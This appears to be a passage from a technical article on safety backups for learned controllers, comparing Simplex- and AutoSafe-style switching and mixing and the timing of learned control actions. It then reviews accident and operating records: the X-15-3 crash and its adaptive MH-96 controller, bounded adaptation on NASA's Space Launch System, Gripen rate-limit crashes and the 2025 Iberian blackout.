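Mixing has a very large advantage for the quadrotor, but Simplex did slightly better in the glucose task, where the controller adjusts a simulated patient's insulin. The safety limits in that task are 10 and 1,000, around a resting glucose level of 138. They are so wide that the absence of violations means little medically.

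The trials also varied how early the backup takes over. A setting of 0 puts the boundary at the edge of the region that the backup can hold, and 1 gives the backup permanent control. The quadrotor and robot results in the table use a setting of 0.5. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation in each of these two tasks. At 0.75, neither method had any violations, but Simplex scored higher than AutoSafe with the four-legged robot (1,970 against 1,479), so smooth mixing is not always the better choice.

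Simplex had the higher glucose score at every setting, including 1, where the same backup has full control in both methods and the scores should be equal. At that setting, Simplex scored −130 and AutoSafe scored −142, so chance or some other difference between the programs probably explains part of the gap.

Switching to the backup controller early did not always reduce the return. On the cart-pole, Simplex's return rose from 385 to 431 as the setting increased from 0 to 0.75, and fell to 304 only when the backup had permanent control. AutoSafe's return fell slightly, from 478 to 469, before dropping to 304 as well.

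A backup can speed up learning if the learner trains on the backup's actions. In Real-DRL, the share of training examples that come from the backup rises as the machine nears the edge of safety. In the paper's illustration, that share is 40% when V is 0.4 and 100% when V is 1. Mao and colleagues found that learning from the backup made training on a simulated cart-pole faster and more stable, and after 50 episodes the backup rarely had to intervene.

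AutoSafe also ran on a real cart-pole. A small onboard computer used the mixed policy to control the cart 50 times a second, while a separate workstation trained the policy and occasionally sent new settings. Over three runs, the system stayed safe while its performance improved and the backup's weight declined. Slow updates were tolerable here because the protection did not depend on the workstation.

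### Acting less often

Haroon and colleagues used a backup controller so that a learned policy could act less often, which saves computing and communication. The policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. If a monitor predicts that the tilt will exceed a threshold at the end of that time, the backup issues its own command and holds it for the shortest permitted interval, 40 or 50 milliseconds.

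They compared this with a classical trigger, which uses a model to pick the longest interval over which the deviation should still shrink fast enough. They also tried a fixed controller that acted at regular intervals, each about as long as the average learned interval.

| Simulated system | Average interval, learned timing | Average interval, classical trigger | Ratio | Fixed controller's interval |
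|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.202 s | 1.91 | 0.397 s (unstable) |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.212 s | 1.45 | 0.317 s (unstable) |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.080 s | 3.51 | 0.290 s (unstable) |

The fixed controller lost control of all three systems, on average within 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. Without a correction, the pendulum's deviation grows by a factor of e in 0.258 seconds and almost fivefold in 0.397 seconds. The learned policy stayed in control because it waited while the system was near balance and acted quickly when it began to diverge, so the average time between actions is a poor guide to safety.

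With the longer intervals, the overall size of the tilt over 50 seconds was about 23 times as large as with the classical trigger on the pendulum, 25 times on the cart-pole and 14 times on the quadrotor. All of these runs stayed stable, but if a fault occurred later, the machine would already be much further from balance. By the earlier formula, a starting deviation 23 times as large shortens the exit time by about 3.1/λ seconds.

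Policies trained without the backup ended up with shorter intervals, by factors of 1.27 to 1.84. Policies trained with a penalty for unsafe predictions instead of the override had intervals 21 to 52 per cent shorter than those trained with the override, and their violation rate reached 35 per cent on the quadrotor.

In a last simulation, a quadrotor with 12 state variables held each command for an average of 0.302 seconds. The learned policy never triggered the backup, even when the researchers changed the aircraft's mass or disturbed its thrust. If it had, the backup would not have stabilised the aircraft, because it held each command for 40 milliseconds and becomes unstable at 37. Under the backup, a small deviation could grow by 19 per cent per step and double in about 0.16 seconds. Haroon and colleagues chose this setting to see how the learned policy would perform without a valid guarantee.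 They suggest a shorter holding time or a redesigned backup to restore the guarantee.

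## What accident and operating records show

The fullest record of a fatal accident involving an adaptive controller is that of the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft that broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

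The X-15-3's controller adjusted one gain per axis by a fixed rule rather than learning a policy from data. Like a learning program, though, it had to adopt a suitable policy before the old one did harm. No learned policy appears in the records of the Gripen fighter, NASA's Space Launch System or the Iberian blackout of 2025 either. Such records can show how and how quickly control is lost, but not how often a late update of a learned policy causes an accident.

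### How the X-15-3 set its own gains

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. On a high flight, the aircraft climbed under rocket power until there was almost no air for its control surfaces to work on, then glided back down into dense air. In the earlier model, x′ = (a − bk)x, the strength b fell nearly to zero and rose again within minutes. Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that changed its gains automatically.

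NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 controller set its gain. The controller compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot had commanded and multiplied the difference by the gain. A high gain made the aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain made the control loop oscillate. The controller therefore measured the strength of the signal at the frequency where this oscillation begins. It raised the gain while the signal was weak and lowered it once the signal passed a preset level. By design, this kept the gain close to the level that would make the loop unstable, and it did not require measuring speed or altitude.

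The gain depended on that one signal. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and quick stick movements all contain some of the same frequency, so they drove the gain too low. This rarely mattered, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere. Setting the gain too high was dangerous. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation on top of it. The gain then rose past the stable limit, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed and then sustained itself.

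During descents from high altitude, the gain could also stay at its maximum for a while as the control surfaces regained their effect. NASA attributes this delay to slack in the mechanical linkages, which kept the loop from responding until a disturbance was large enough to take it up. Before the first flight, engineers had seen the problem on a ground simulator, where the excess gain shook the pilot's controls. They slowed the servos to match the actuators and made the gain fall faster once shaking began.

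On two flights, the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, a modest pitch command triggered the loss of control while the pitch gain was far above its stable limit. The aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch commands had the surfaces moving at full speed, they could not also respond to roll commands.

Still, the controller gave acceptable handling in a simulator even when engineers made the airframe so unstable that nobody could fly it unaided. Pilots preferred it to fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere, and in 65 flights it had only two lasting failures that affected its performance. One fatal loss in 65 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.04 and 8 per cent per flight, and it involved one experimental aircraft, so it is weak evidence about adaptive control in general.

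### The last flight of the X-15-3

The aircraft carried several experiments, including a motor-driven probe in a wing-tip pod that had not flown at high altitude before. A minute after launch, the probe's motor began to arc and disturbed the whole electrical system. The table follows the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event | Seconds after the disturbance began |
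|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | Electrical disturbance begins at about 90,000 feet | 0 |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights | 21 |
| 10:31:40 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift | 33 |
| 10:32:28 | He reports the loss of the pitch and roll dampers | 81 |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the thrusters | 118 |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in good shape | 138 |
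| 10:33:53 | The disturbance ends | 166 |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | 174 |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive | 203 |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate | 210 |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up | 227 |

Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* explains how the gain was first too low and then too high. The electrical noise pushed it down during the climb. This would have been harmless in dense air, but the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rocket thrusters that steer the aircraft in near-vacuum, arming them when the gain rose to 90 per cent of its maximum and shutting them off when it fell to 60 per cent. Because the gain was low, the automatic thrusters were off for most of the coast over the top, and no light in the cockpit showed this.

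Adams then took over with the manual thrusters. His main attitude display had two modes, and he apparently mistook one for the other, so his corrections turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. At 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered the spin.

During the spin, all the gains rose to their maximum because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signal that would normally have lowered them. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and was soon descending at about 160,000 feet per minute, according to The X-Hunters' *America's Forgotten Astronaut*. In a standard atmosphere, the air at 60,000 feet is about 17 times as dense as at 120,000 feet. The X-15-3 descended between those altitudes in about 24 seconds, during which the control surfaces rapidly regained their effect and the pitch gain needed to fall.

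Thompson and Welsh write that commands from either the pilot or the system itself set off an oscillation in the pitch loop and kept the gain from falling. The tail surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so each full cycle took about 1.5 seconds. The aircraft broke up about 11 cycles later.

The MH-96 kept the gain at its maximum because it lacked a usable measurement of how badly that gain was performing, not because it was slow to compute a new one. A faster gain changer with the same measurement would also have kept the gain at its maximum. Adams could have lowered the gain by hand. Thompson and Welsh give the lack of any warning, the violent motion and the high acceleration as reasons why he did not.

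### How much the controller was to blame

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a simulation study by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, attributes much of the accident to the controller. They simulated the aircraft and its MH-96 controller, and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effect in the right tail surface 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, departed from its planned path near the top of the climb and spun, while the adaptive gain oscillated.

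They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the fault. The aircraft completed the flight almost as well as it did undamaged, even though the weakened surface was no more effective than an intact one limited to 6 degrees of movement instead of 30. The new controller adds an adaptive correction to ordinary feedback policies designed for ten points along the flight path. Before adapting, it subtracts the error caused by a surface reaching its limit, so it does not keep raising its gains when the surface cannot move further. Dydek and colleagues conclude that such a controller would have brought all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights home safely.

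That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. Thompson and Welsh describe depressed gains and inactive thrusters, not a weakened tail surface, and the simulated aircraft had no thrusters. Dydek and colleagues limited the angle of the surfaces but mention no limit on their speed, and the real surfaces reached their speed limit in the final oscillation. The simulated fault lasted until the end of the run, whereas the real disturbance stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from its spin.

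Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the accident largely from the radio transcript because, they said, no flight recordings were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gain and the aircraft's attitude. The journal version of Dydek's account, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful and uses the phrase "might have led" when connecting the controller and the aircraft to the crash.

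NASA's later reviews start with the electrical fault. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, argue that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions and led to an inevitable loss of control. Barshi and colleagues blame the untested experiment for starting the accident, and both the cockpit design and ground control for failing to alert Adams. They think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They agree, however, that the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. (These reviews share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

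Treating the spin and the break-up separately partly reconciles the accounts. NASA's explanation of the spin is better supported because it fits the recorded gains and the known state of the thrusters. All sides agree that the MH-96 contributed to the break-up. Thompson and Welsh say that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to cope with exactly such practical complications.

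It isn't clear from the record that a faster update would have saved Adams. Even if the gain had dropped at 10:34:37, he would still have been upside down in a steep dive at nearly five times the speed of sound. People on the ground had a better opportunity to act earlier, in the 174 seconds between the start of the disturbance and the report of the spin. Barshi and colleagues also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as procedure required. Thompson and Welsh suggest faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They also question whether the aircraft needed an adaptive controller, because fixed gains had worked satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound.

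### Adaptation within bounds on the Space Launch System

NASA nevertheless put an adaptive controller on its Space Launch System, a large rocket for crewed flights. Orr, who helped investigate the X-15 accident, also helped develop the controller's algorithm. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes how engineers examined the controller before the rocket's first flight.

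The rocket's conventional controller uses gains set in advance for each stage of the ascent. The adaptive part multiplies these gains by a number that is normally close to 1. The number rises when the rocket responds more sluggishly than expected, falls when rapid oscillations appear in the commands, and otherwise drifts back towards 1. It always stays between 0.5 and 2.

The MH-96 also had upper and lower limits on its gain, but the same limits had to cover both near-vacuum and dense air, so the maximum could be far too high for the current conditions. On the Space Launch System, the limits move with the planned gain, so a false measurement can shift the gain from its planned value by at most a factor of two.

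Bounds of this kind are safe only if the conventional controller tolerates the whole range. In the worked example, where a is 1 and bk is 1.5, halving the gain of a healthy system lowers bk to 0.75 and makes the system unstable. At Mach 0.90, the X-29's digital controller lost stability at 178 per cent of normal gain, so it would not have tolerated a doubling. The bounds also limit how much the adaptation can help. If the motor in the example loses two thirds of its effect, doubling the gain raises bk only to 1, at which deviations stop growing but do not shrink.

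VanZwieten and colleagues checked both what the adaptive part could repair and what harm it could do:

- A mathematical stability proof covers the terms that raise the gain and return it to normal, in a slightly modified version of the algorithm. It leaves out the term that lowers the gain when oscillations appear, which is the function that failed on the X-15-3.
- A separate analysis asked how far the gain could vary over time, in the worst case, without destabilising a healthy rocket. NASA built this check into its regular design work, so that engineers can tighten the bounds if the margin shrinks.
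- In detailed simulations, adaptation raised the tolerable gain error by an average of 5 decibels, or a further factor of about 1.8. It cost about 5 degrees of phase margin, where the guideline is 30 degrees.
- An F/A-18 fighter that imitated the slower rocket flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories with the algorithm.

Ordinary random simulations varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings, but they hardly tested the adaptive part because the conventional controller handled the variations alone. The engineers therefore doubled the size of most variations and wrote 48 extreme cases. In one, the engines' steering and the rocket's flexible structure drove each other into an oscillation that exceeded the steering actuators' endurance limit. With adaptation switched on, the gain fell and the actuators survived. VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that there may be failures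 nobody thought to simulate. The designers of the X-15-3 had not considered the combination of events that destroyed it.

### The Gripen and the speed of its control surfaces

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The accident involved no adaptation. According to Stein, the aircraft's deviations grew about half as fast as the X-29's, so they doubled roughly every quarter of a second. Stein lectured before the official findings were out, so he relied on press reports that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

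A limit on how fast a control surface can move matters most when commands are large. Stein's rule is that a surface can follow an oscillating command only if the command's amplitude times its frequency stays below the speed limit. At the X-15's limit of 26 degrees per second, a surface can follow a swing of 5 degrees either way at up to 5.2 radians per second, but a swing of 10 degrees either way at only up to 2.6 radians per second.

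A control surface falls behind when it is commanded to move faster than it can. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin of an aircraft like the Gripen. A simple calculation shows that a smooth, repeated command demanding 2.2 times the available speed can use up this margin. The surface then moves in a triangular wave that lags the command by 45 degrees, and its response shrinks to about 57 per cent of the commanded movement. As a result, the control force arrives too late and is weaker than an unstable aircraft needs.

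The pilot can make this worse by reacting to the late response with an even larger command. FlightGlobal reports that such pilot-induced oscillations destroyed two Gripens. Saab had already redesigned the control laws when Stein described the first crash, so the first redesign evidently did not solve the problem. A later software version added 11 filters that limit the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approach their top speed.

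The Gripen is therefore evidence that the recoverable set can shrink within a second, even while the policy and the machine stay the same. A new policy would have had to arrive before the control surfaces reached their speed limit, because any later policy would have had to use the same saturated surfaces. The later software accordingly holds back commands before the surfaces saturate.

### The Iberian blackout

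Power grids can also diverge faster than people can correct them. On 28 April 2025, generators in Spain began to disconnect at 12:32, and the cascade that followed lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Spain and Portugal lost their entire national loads of 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

A panel of 49 experts investigated the 2025 Iberian blackout for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. It found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, inconsistent rules for regulating voltage, and generators that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected. The panel did not list a learned policy among the causes. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the system's inability to control excessive voltage a key factor.

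In such a cascade, when a generator that helps to hold the voltage down disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, the voltage may rise further and cause the next one to disconnect. The deviation grows in jumps, unlike that of a falling pole, so the exponential formula for the exit time does not apply. Correction must still take effect before the deviation becomes too large. An operator who waited for the first disconnection would have had at most 90 seconds to notice the problem, find the cause and act. An automatic device that responds within a second could have acted many times in that period if it was connected and its settings allowed it to respond.

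The panel's findings suggest that this condition was part of the problem. Gaps in voltage control mean some corrections were missing or badly coordinated, and speeding up the existing controls alone would not have fixed that. The 90 seconds also cover only the last stage. The panel's earlier factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E 'Factual Report' on 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'*, follows events from 9:00 that morning, three and a half hours before the collapse. As with the X-15-3, the best chance to intervene may have come well before the system began to diverge quickly.
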